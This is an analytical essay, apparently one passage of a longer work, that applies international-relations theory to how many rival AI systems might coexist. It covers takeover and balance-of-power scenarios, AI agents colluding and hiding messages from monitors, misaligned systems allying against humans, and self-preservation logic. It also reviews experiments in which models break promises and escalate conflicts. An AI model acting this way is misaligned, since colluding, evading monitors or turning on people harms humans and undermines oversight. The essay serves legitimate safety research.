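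If A attacks B and there are no other systems, B has to impose the penalty itself. With four systems, the penalty depends largely on whether C and D would stop trading with A even though it had not harmed them. A norm against attack would give them a reason to stop, though fear of being attacked next might be enough.

Larger numbers also protect the systems by making it harder for one to disable all the others. If A has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each of five rivals, its chance of disabling all five is only 59 per cent. A system that isn't sure it is ahead has a further reason for caution, because a stronger rival may attack it while it is still preparing to strike. This complicates the case for inspections between states, since an inspection that revealed which project was ahead could remove a doubt that was restraining the leader.

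Survival in this model falls far short of order. The model assumes that a completed defence works, and each system defends only itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with several systems than with one, because at least some might share human values. But they recognise that long conflicts between the systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty".

### Coalitions from self-interest

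Even if no AI system wins at once, one might win slowly. The AI researcher Beren Millidge considers this possibility in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). A system with a small lead has more resources to invest, so it should grow faster and eventually overwhelm its rivals. This often happens in strategy games such as *Civilization* when one person plays against the computer. When several people play, they see what is happening and combine against the leader. Millidge expects AI systems of roughly similar strength to do the same and settle into "a somewhat stable AGI oligopoly" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They would need only to foresee that the leader could defeat them one at a time, not to share common values.

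This is Waltz's argument with a stronger assumption, because Millidge supposes the systems maximise their relative power. Bull denied that states do this, and a system whose goal is to run a hospital network might not either. Millidge acknowledges in a footnote that coalitions form more readily in games than they did in history. Players can talk instantly and mostly want to win, whereas empires communicated slowly and had other aims. He thinks coalitions became the main limit on European empires around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. But Europeans were developing the doctrine of the balance in the same period, so we can't tell from his example whether self-interest was enough to produce these coalitions.

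Fast growth would also leave the weaker systems little time to organise. Suppose A has a strength of 40 and grows by 10 per cent a month, while B, C and D have 60 together and grow by 5 per cent. A matches their combined strength when

40 × 1.10ᵗ = 60 × 1.05ᵗ,

which gives *t* ≈ 8.7 months. After that, a coalition comes too late however willing its members are. Millidge thinks the period in which a coalition could win would probably be fairly long unless growth is extremely fast. If extra resources brought diminishing returns at some point, the leaders' growth would also level off, and coalitions of roughly equal strength could then hold one another in check indefinitely.

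Games also differ from the AI case because players have all accepted the same rules and usually know who is winning and what victory requires. AI systems might not know one another's strength, or even how many others exist. The outcome Millidge describes doesn't sound peaceful, either. In his experience, the players' alliances usually form two evenly matched blocs that fight until the end of the game. Wight would have called this a simple balance, but its stability would do little to reassure people living between the two blocs.

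Millidge suggests that the systems could agree to divide all available resources in proportion to their power, which would spare each of them the losses of fighting. But they would need an agreed way to measure power and a rule for revising the shares when one of them outgrew the others. The powers that partitioned Poland faced similar questions, and the first partition did not settle them. In a talk he published a few days later, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge said of a world with many AI systems that "we kind of have no real clue what's going on".

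### Rules with penalties

Other writers doubt that self-interest would lead to an acceptable order. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, worry more about collusion between AI agents than about war. When agents that each behave well alone interact, they may start to divide a market between them without being told to, and may hide messages to one another in prices or product descriptions. An auditor who examines each agent separately would miss this.

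They propose a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what monitors can observe, what penalty each action carries, and how to record and review the evidence. The aim is to make obedience the best choice for an agent whatever its goals. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule, and a monitor catches it with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *s*. The agent is better off obeying when *d* × *s* > 10. If the monitor catches half of all breaches, any penalty above 20 is enough. If the agents learn to hide their messages and the monitor catches only one breach in twenty, the penalty must exceed 200.

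Despite the paper's title, this arrangement is closer to a state's government of its citizens than to an institution in Bull's sense. Human designers make the rules and can punish the agents, so the agents do not live in anarchy. The agents also don't have to regard the rules as binding, and Pierucci and colleagues start from the fear that capable models won't. The arrangement might work well for agents that sell goods online, but it offers less help if the agents become too strong for any overseer to punish. Other agents would then have to impose the penalties, at some loss to themselves, which again raises the English School's question of why they would do so.

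*Multipolar AI is Underrated* comes nearer to the idea of an international society. In the most decentralised world it describes, AI agents, people and mixed organisations cooperate through "distributed protocols, institutions, and shared norms". It acknowledges that such a world would face repeated takeover attempts, and situations in which each party's pursuit of its own interest leaves them all worse off. Most of the remedies it favours rely on engineering rather than trust. One is to build computer systems in which each component has only the access it needs for its task, so that an intruder who breaks into one part can't reach the others. Another, taken from work by Andrew Critch and colleagues, is to let programs read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate.

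Readable code could solve part of the coalition problem. In the earlier example, B needed to believe that C and D would each join with a probability above 0.76. If B can read their programs and confirm that both will fight if it does, it can join without relying on a norm or on their reputations. No eighteenth-century minister could examine an ally's intentions in this way. But the code B reads has to be the code C and D run, and they must not change it before the fighting starts. B also has to understand the code, and developers can't yet fully explain the behaviour of today's models, which consist of billions of numbers set by training. Even perfect inspection would show B only whether the others will keep an agreement, and all three would still have to decide which agreement to make.

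### An agreement that leaves humans out

If AI systems became this good at making agreements, people might have no part in them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against the hope that people could stay in control by setting hostile AI systems against one another. It holds that "misaligned" systems, whose goals conflict with human goals and with each other's, could still cooperate. Better reasoners may converge on similar methods, so that each can predict the others and coordinate with them without communicating. They could also exchange hidden messages. Or they could read each other's code and jointly build a successor whose goals combine theirs in agreed proportions, then hand it all their resources.

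The essay's central argument does not depend on any of these techniques. The argument is that powerful parties cooperate against weak ones because they can negotiate with each other faster and more fully than they can with the weak. In the essay's example, two colonising nations hate each other, and a member of a local tribe offers to help one of them cheat the other. The nations' envoys meet each other all the time but see the tribesman only occasionally. They guess what he is planning, use his offer as a bargaining chip in their own dispute, and eventually make a deal at the tribe's expense.

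One real case is the restraint European powers showed one another while dividing Africa. An associational balance among AI systems, in which each accepted some responsibility for the common order, could likewise be stable but disastrous for people. Common norms protect the parties to them, and the English School's case for such norms doesn't establish who those parties will be.

AI systems that jointly built a successor would end their anarchy by merging, which would create a universal empire by consent rather than a balance of power. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that individuals escape anarchy by agreeing to obey a sovereign. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, points out a classic difficulty with this. If promises mean nothing until someone can enforce them, it is hard to see how people in anarchy could make the promise that creates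 an enforcer. AI systems that could read each other's code might be able to make such a promise.

The essay is less convincing about how easily the systems would agree. Two systems that predict each other perfectly can still disagree about whether to split the gains equally or by strength. The colonial analogy also holds only if people have little to do with the systems, but people build them, question them every day and control the chips and electricity they run on. In the coalition example, a state with a strength of 10 mattered a great deal only when the others could not win without it. People's place in any bargain would probably also depend on whether the systems still needed something from them.

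A commenter on the essay objects that systems partly aligned with humanity would have an obvious shared cause and would form a coalition, which the misaligned systems would oppose. The commenter compares the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. But the Soviet Union did much of the Allies' fighting and did not share their democracy, which weakens the comparison. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a more modest comparison, to small states that gain influence by joining larger coalitions.

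### Why states can bear anarchy

All of these arguments draw on relations among states, so it matters how closely AI systems resemble states. The English School has begun to consider AI. *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* revisits its ideas, along with those of eight other schools, in light of AI's effects on international relations. Treating AI systems themselves as possible members of a society goes a step further. The comparison below applies one of Bull's arguments to a case he did not consider, and none of the three positions on AI depends on this comparison.

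Hobbes thought life without government was unbearable for individuals because even the weakest person can kill the strongest. Bull replied that states are very unlike individuals. He cited Spinoza's observation that a person has to sleep, often falls ill and finally grows old, while a state can defend itself without depending on any one of its members. He also cited the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz, who held that war never consists of a single instantaneous blow and that a defeated state may recover. Finally, states are not equally vulnerable. Great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have often been safer than their continental neighbours.

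Having many copies helps software survive a single blow, since a system running in twenty data centres can lose nineteen and keep going. But the copies are identical, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one may let it into all. Millidge imagines an attacker that deletes every copy of a rival, or introduces small errors that weaken it without anyone noticing. An attacker might also alter a rival's goals and leave it running under the same name. States have no close equivalent. When Qin conquered its neighbours, the survivors could see who had fallen, but a system in a coalition might not know that an enemy had rewritten one of its allies.

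A system of this kind doesn't sleep or grow old, but its developers can switch it off, and they often replace their models within months. Conventions hold only while the parties expect to meet again. Suppose keeping a convention is worth 1 to a system in each later month, breaking it is worth 5 once, and the system has a probability *q* of still operating from one month to the next. It can expect *q*/(1 − *q*) more months. If *q* is 0.95, that is 19 months and the system does better to keep the convention, but if *q* is 0.8, it is only 4 months and the system gains by breaking it. A state rarely has to plan for an end that close. A system that expects a successor with the same goals can plan further ahead, provided the others will treat the successor as bound by its predecessor's promises.

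Whether strong systems would be safer than weak ones depends on how well they can defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe an attacker and a defender who both search the defender's software for flaws. If there are twenty flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found only 5 per cent of the time. If the defender finds and fixes nineteen, it stops a random attack 95 per cent of the time. A system with the resources to do this might have something like the security of a great power. MAIM, by contrast, depends on the strongest projects being easy to wreck, so it makes states more like Hobbes's individuals.

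Greater vulnerability need not lead to war. In 1981 Bull thought nuclear weapons had not yet made states as vulnerable to one another as individuals are, since most states still could not destroy the others. He observed that fear had kept the nuclear powers in a hostile posture but had not driven them towards a world government, and that many people thought it had made anarchy more tolerable. For AI systems, the corresponding fear would have to be of destruction or of failing to achieve their goals. Pierucci and colleagues review the theory that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal if someone shuts it down. By the same reasoning, it might readily sacrifice one copy if another copy with the same goal survived, so a threat to a single data centre might not deter it.

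Hobbes argued that anarchy among states is also bearable because each sovereign protects the work and lives of its own subjects. As Bull puts it, the powers that create anarchy outside their borders make social life possible within them. An AI system need not protect anyone, so anarchy between two systems might be tolerable for them while people suffered most of the harm.

Even Hobbes's states have some rules, which he called the articles of peace, such as keeping agreements, sparing envoys and being ready to pardon. But Bull stresses that these are rules of prudence, which a state has to follow only when doing so is safe. Conventions among AI systems would have the same weakness. A system would have the least reason to follow them when it expected to be shut down or could disable a rival before anyone noticed, which is when a norm would be most useful.

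The comparison with states also works only when there are few AI systems. Millidge distinguishes an oligopoly of a few systems from a world with vast numbers of them, and thinks we could understand the latter better through economics and evolution than by studying individual strategies. Bull's institutions depend on members being able to recognise one another and remember who broke a promise. This would be difficult among systems that can copy themselves and change their names at will.

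### Order by conditioning

Norms may not be the only way to produce restraint. In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull allowed that order could in principle come from conditioning instead of rules. Rules help people choose between possible actions, and people conditioned to act in line with common goals would not need that help. This is mostly a thought experiment for human beings, but it is a practical possibility for AI, because developers already shape models' behaviour by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. If training left a system with no tendency to attack its rivals, it would not need a norm against doing so.

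Training may produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers trained an agent in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles, ignored the coin and ran to the end. Similarly, if a system trained to leave its rivals alone had met only strong rivals in training, it might have learned to leave only strong rivals alone, and nobody would find out until a weak one appeared.

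Rulers who share a norm can settle new cases by argument. If one of them breaks it, the others can demand an explanation, reject a bad one and agree on how the norm applies next time. Conditioning alone doesn't enable AI systems to argue this way, although systems trained to discuss and revise rules might be able to. Bull's distinction would then be less sharp, because these systems' respect for the rules would itself be a product of training.

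Conditioning would also make similar systems behave alike. If B, C and D come from the same developer and have the same training, probably either all of them will resist A or none will. B then needs 57 per cent confidence in its allies rather than 76, as the coalition example showed. But their similarity would also make it easier for them to collude against people, and a single mistake in their training would affect them all.

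Conditioning might remove the need for a common norm among AI systems, but the developers who do the conditioning would still need one. If three rival companies or governments each train their own systems, each may be tempted to make its system a little less restrained than the others. To prevent this, they would have to agree on what to train for, allow some inspection, and decide what to do about a developer that cheats.

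## Evidence on whether AI systems share and keep rules

Nobody has yet observed independent AI systems dealing with one another as rival powers. The closest evidence comes from games in which researchers give rival roles to copies of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and record what the copies do.

Such a game can test whether a model merely knows a rule, follows it as a convention, or treats it as a norm. A model that merely knows the rule can state it or recognise a breach. A model that follows it as a convention would switch if the others switched, while one that treats it as a norm would obey even when a breach would benefit it and go unpunished. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) warns that a model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before. Researchers therefore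 have to measure what models do as well as what they write.

### Conventions among copies of one model

The best-known experiment on conventions is a naming game described in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). It used populations of 24 copies of a model. The program repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Each copy saw the results of its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a wider population.

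Every population nevertheless came to use a single letter, and with three of the four models this took about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 copies also agreed. The copies mostly repeated a choice that had matched their partner's and switched after one that had not. In one set of trials, they did so 99.4 per cent of the time when their first choice had matched and 97.3 per cent of the time when it had failed.

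Which letter won depended partly on a small asymmetry in how the copies reacted to failure. In a version with only the letters Q and M, copies with no memory chose each about equally often, but their populations settled on M more often than on Q. A copy of Llama 3.1 that had tried M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of trials. When the researchers swapped the letters in its memory, it chose Q in only 45 per cent. Testing one copy on its first move would not have shown which convention a population would adopt.

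Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used the rival letter to populations that had already agreed. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one copy in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any pressure. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the share also varies with the size of the population, so a convention that looks secure in a small trial may be fragile in a large one, or the reverse.

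Anagnou and Salge would call the agreed letter a norm, though a weak case of one. They count a regularity as a norm if members maintain it by affecting something at stake for one another, and if similar groups could have settled on a different one. In the terms used here it is a convention, since a copy that chooses another letter loses points but doesn't owe anyone an explanation. The second condition can fail. They describe a follow-up study of eleven pairs of words. For each pair, all populations above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word, and that size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also found that coordination can strengthen, create or reverse the preferences of individual agents.

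Critics objected that the models may only have been reproducing what they had read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the critics' account of how a copy picks its word overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The objection matters less for stability than it might seem, because a convention that models learned from books would still coordinate them. But it makes the result a poor guide to situations that nobody has written about.

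A more serious limitation is that neither letter is worth more than the other and no copy gains by using a different letter from its partner, whereas B could gain a province by deserting C. The models, which also included Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those of late 2026. Every population consisted of copies of one model.

Agreement can also be harmful. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that conforming to one another can lead agents that behave well individually into a lasting harmful state. A few hostile agents could cause this, and the population did not recover after the hostile agents stopped.

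### Promises and leaders in Diplomacy

Unlike the naming game, the board game Diplomacy tempts players to break their promises. Seven players each control a European power. They negotiate, in private if they wish, and then all submit their orders at once. The rules do not enforce promises. Diplomacy is close to the kind of game Millidge had in mind when he predicted that AI systems would combine against a leader.

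In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had a range of models play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Each model played 20 games. After each round of negotiation, every player rated the others on a scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). Relations between France and the other players worsened steeply as France gained territory, except when Claude Opus 4 played France.

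This could be the beginning of balancing, but the article describes the result in two ways. The main text refers to the other players' view of the leader, which would fit Millidge's prediction. A caption refers to the leader's view of the others, which would suggest a would-be hegemon turning on its neighbours. Either way, the ratings measure attitudes, and Duffy and colleagues did not count how often the weaker players attacked the leader together, so whether models form coalitions against a hegemon remains open.

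Duffy and colleagues also checked whether models kept their promises, using eight games for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 about 51 per cent. The models broke 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral, but 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues think this shows some understanding of strategic trade-offs, since a promise of neutrality is easy to keep. Incompetence could also explain part of the difference, because they counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models often wrote invalid orders, particularly when trying to support another unit. They used another model, GPT-4o, to identify promises and judge whether the player had kept them.

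One result may be evidence of self-restraint. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it was large. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the researchers removed negotiation from the game, but by only 0.65 when the players could talk. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 behaved as Butterfield hoped strong states would. But o3 may just have valued its allies' help, or Kimi K2 may have gained more from negotiation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

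Models can use the vocabulary of the balance of power. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tests whether they recommend that a state balance against a rising power, side with it, leave the balancing to others or seek more power for itself. The answers are evidence of a model's knowledge and advice, which may differ from its behaviour when it plays one of the states.

### Crises between two or three players

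In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crises against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model announced its intended action and separately chose its actual one, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Actions matched announcements about 70 per cent of the time, but less often as the stakes rose. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements in 84 per cent of cases, but 70 per cent of its middle-level actions went further than it had announced. This pattern resembles Hobbes's articles of peace, which a state has to keep only when it is safe to do so.

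No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars attribute this to a norm as well as to fear. That idea must have appeared often in the models' training data, but at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of Payne's games, and the models mostly discussed their use as a practical matter. The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when they were losing, so Butterfield's advice to leave an enemy room for a bargain had no visible influence.

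GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. It tried to strike only military targets. In games without a deadline, its highest level of escalation was typically 175 on a scale that reached 1,000 at all-out nuclear war, and it lost every such game against another model. With a deadline, the typical figure rose to 900. Payne suspects the model's restraint came from training that rewards answers people approve of. If he is right, the training produced something like a norm, but one that weakened when defeat was close.

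Payne's experiment shows that models can reason about credibility and deterrence, and that a familiar prohibition did not bind them in the roles they were given. Its design makes it hard to conclude more. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, so a model may have been acting a part. Some scenarios also warned that an opportunity might not come again. There were only two players, so no third state could condemn a breach or join the weaker side, and the experiment can't test whether models would help to uphold a prohibition.

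Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game to compare two players with three. In each period every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The best result for a player is to attack while the others do nothing, and the worst is to do nothing while another attacks. Peace is better for everyone than a general attack. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 320 games, with these results:

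| Version of the game | Games ending in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

Part of the increase with three players comes from having one more player who might attack, but individual players were also more likely to attack. By Chupilkin's counts, 79 of the 160 players (49 per cent) attacked in the two-player games, compared with 149 of 240 (62 per cent) in the three-player games. Waltz would have expected this. But the game has no alliances, so it leaves out the main thing a third power can contribute to a balance.

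The games of known length support the earlier argument that conventions hold only while the parties expect to meet again. When the models knew there would be exactly ten periods, 60 of the 80 games ended in an attack in the first period. Several models worked backwards from the last period, when there was no future left to protect, and concluded that they should attack immediately.

Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced conflict by letting the players signal and reciprocate. The timing of the attacks makes this doubtful. Players could read each other's messages only from the second period, but 33 of the 34 attacks in these games came in the first. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from the prospect of talking or from the change in the instructions. After a peaceful first period, the players almost always stayed at peace whether or not they could talk.

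In one game GPT-5 proposed that any player wishing to end the peace should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period ahead, so that neither player need fear a surprise. This was an unprompted suggestion of one of Bull's "rules of the game". About 29 per cent of GPT-5's messages proposed procedures of this sort, but 49 per cent argued openly for attacking first, and 96 per cent of its games across all four versions ended in an attack, so GPT-5 could design a rule for keeping the peace without treating it as binding.

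Both studies use models that are now well behind the best. A somewhat newer one, GPT-5.5, took part in *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game with non-binding messages. Near the end of a game, 28 per cent of losing players' messages contained threats the sender could not carry out. That figure covers all 15 models, so it does not show how often GPT-5.5 bluffed.

None of these crises tests Bull's claim that rules survive only while no member is strong enough to ignore them. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closer. Four agents shared a common resource for twelve rounds, and in some versions certain agents could take their share first or had greater rights to the resource. Cooperation among equals did not carry over to the unequal groups. The weaker agents had no way to talk, punish or form a coalition. The experiment therefore shows what happens without a balance of power,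 but not whether one would have restored cooperation.

### Written rules and penalties

A written rule may have little effect unless breaking it has consequences. Pierucci and colleagues tested this in a simulated market to try out their proposal for published rules with automatic penalties. Two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly decided how much of two goods to produce. Each could make one of the goods more cheaply, and both could earn more by quietly dividing the market, each concentrating on one good. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against themselves and one another.

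The firms colluded severely in 50 per cent of runs with no rule and in 44.4 per cent with a written prohibition in their instructions, a difference small enough to be chance. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent when a monitoring program also issued warnings, fined offenders between 35 and 100 per cent of a round's profit and could suspend them from the market. The prohibition alone seemed to make GPT-5 Mini collude more. Its average on a scale of collusion from 0 to 4 rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

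The models could read the prohibition, so they knew the rule in at least a minimal sense, but they didn't treat it as binding when collusion was profitable. Under the third arrangement they responded to the penalties, as Pierucci and colleagues intended. The threat of a penalty wasn't enough by itself, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed fines 427 times.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because the program looked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to judge how much collusion had occurred. A firm could have learned to avoid the pattern that attracted fines while keeping prices high in some other way. Average profits did fall, which suggests that competition increased, but the researchers attribute part of that fall to the fines.

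An obvious next step would be to switch the penalties off halfway through. Anagnou and Salge recommend this kind of test for any supposed norm. If the firms returned to collusion at once, only the penalties had restrained them. If they continued to compete although collusion would pay, the rule itself might have begun to restrain them.

The market had an outside authority, whereas AI systems in anarchy would have to punish one another. In one of several experiments on this that Anagnou and Salge review, twelve copies of a model decided over several rounds how much to give one another, and the better-performing half passed advice to the next generation. Cooperation grew among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o. When the copies could give up some of their own resources to punish one another, Claude did so sparingly and scored somewhat better, while Gemini 1.5 Flash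 punished so much that all its copies ended up worse off.

In another experiment, agents could punish cheats and also those who failed to punish cheats. This is fairly close to what C and D would have to do if A broke a promise to B. The agents sometimes developed this kind of punishment, but it can support bad rules as well as good ones. In two of ten runs with agents told to be bold and vengeful, nearly everyone cheated and the others punished those who tried to stop it.

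More capable reasoning does not necessarily help. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose in each round whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. According to Anagnou and Salge, models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, contributed far less to the common fund than some ordinary models. An agent that sees others will take on the burden of enforcement has a good reason to leave it to them, as D did in the second coalition example.

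All these experiments specify the payoffs, and some also instruct the agents to maximise their own. They show that models can sustain a practice when given a reason to, but provide little evidence about which practices models would sustain without one. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

### What models have in common

Wight thought a states-system needed some cultural unity, and language models have a good deal of it. Their developers train them on much the same books, websites and conversations, so they share languages, examples and knowledge of how people argue about rules. Two models from rival companies can discuss what a treaty means far more easily than Güyük and the Pope could.

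AI systems also seem to have absorbed some social habits. Anagnou and Salge describe experiments in which a model abandoned a correct answer because the other participants in a simulated discussion unanimously gave a wrong one. In a later study, five of six models conformed more when the vote was public or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. These models reacted as though their standing with others mattered. A norm could work through such a concern, but Anagnou and Salge point out that it is so far only a habit copied from human communities. The other participants were only text and could not reward or punish the models.

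AI models can behave differently even when they have read the same instructions and presumably learned from similar texts. Chupilkin found that 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet's. The texts contain Vattel's rules and Butterfield's maxims, but also a large Cold War literature on how to fight with nuclear weapons, which Payne suggests may explain why his models used nuclear weapons so readily. Ancient China's rulers also shared a culture that could support either restraint or conquest.

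The models may share a preference for machine-written text, which would worry people more. Anagnou and Salge cite a study in which models chose between descriptions of products, research papers and films, some written by people and some by models. The models chose the machine-written versions more often than human judges did. This may reflect a preference for a familiar style rather than loyalty to other AI systems, but it could still favour those systems in practice.

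Written principles are a more deliberate source of common norms, and some cover other AI systems. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too, and may be suspicious of those that show ill intent. It should also treat them according to the values that guide how it treats people in similar roles. The courtesy clause is close to a convention, since it depends on what the other agent does, while the values clause is closer to a norm. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks whose instructions a model should follow, and by default gives no authority to text the model receives through tools. These rules help to settle whether a model should obey another system, but not what obligations it has toward that system.

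Pierucci and colleagues' market suggests that a written prohibition can be weak, but they put theirs only in the models' instructions. Training a model on its principles may have a stronger effect. GPT-5.2's concern for civilian targets, which may have come from training, persisted even when it had lost most of its caution.

An AI company's principles apply only to its own models, and Anthropic can revise its constitution without asking OpenAI. In Bull's terms, each company has made and communicated rules, but nobody has agreed on how to interpret them between systems or what should follow a breach. Researchers could test whether models from different developers already share a norm by letting one system gain from breaking a promise to a second, then seeing whether a third objects without being told to, even when objecting leaves it worse off.
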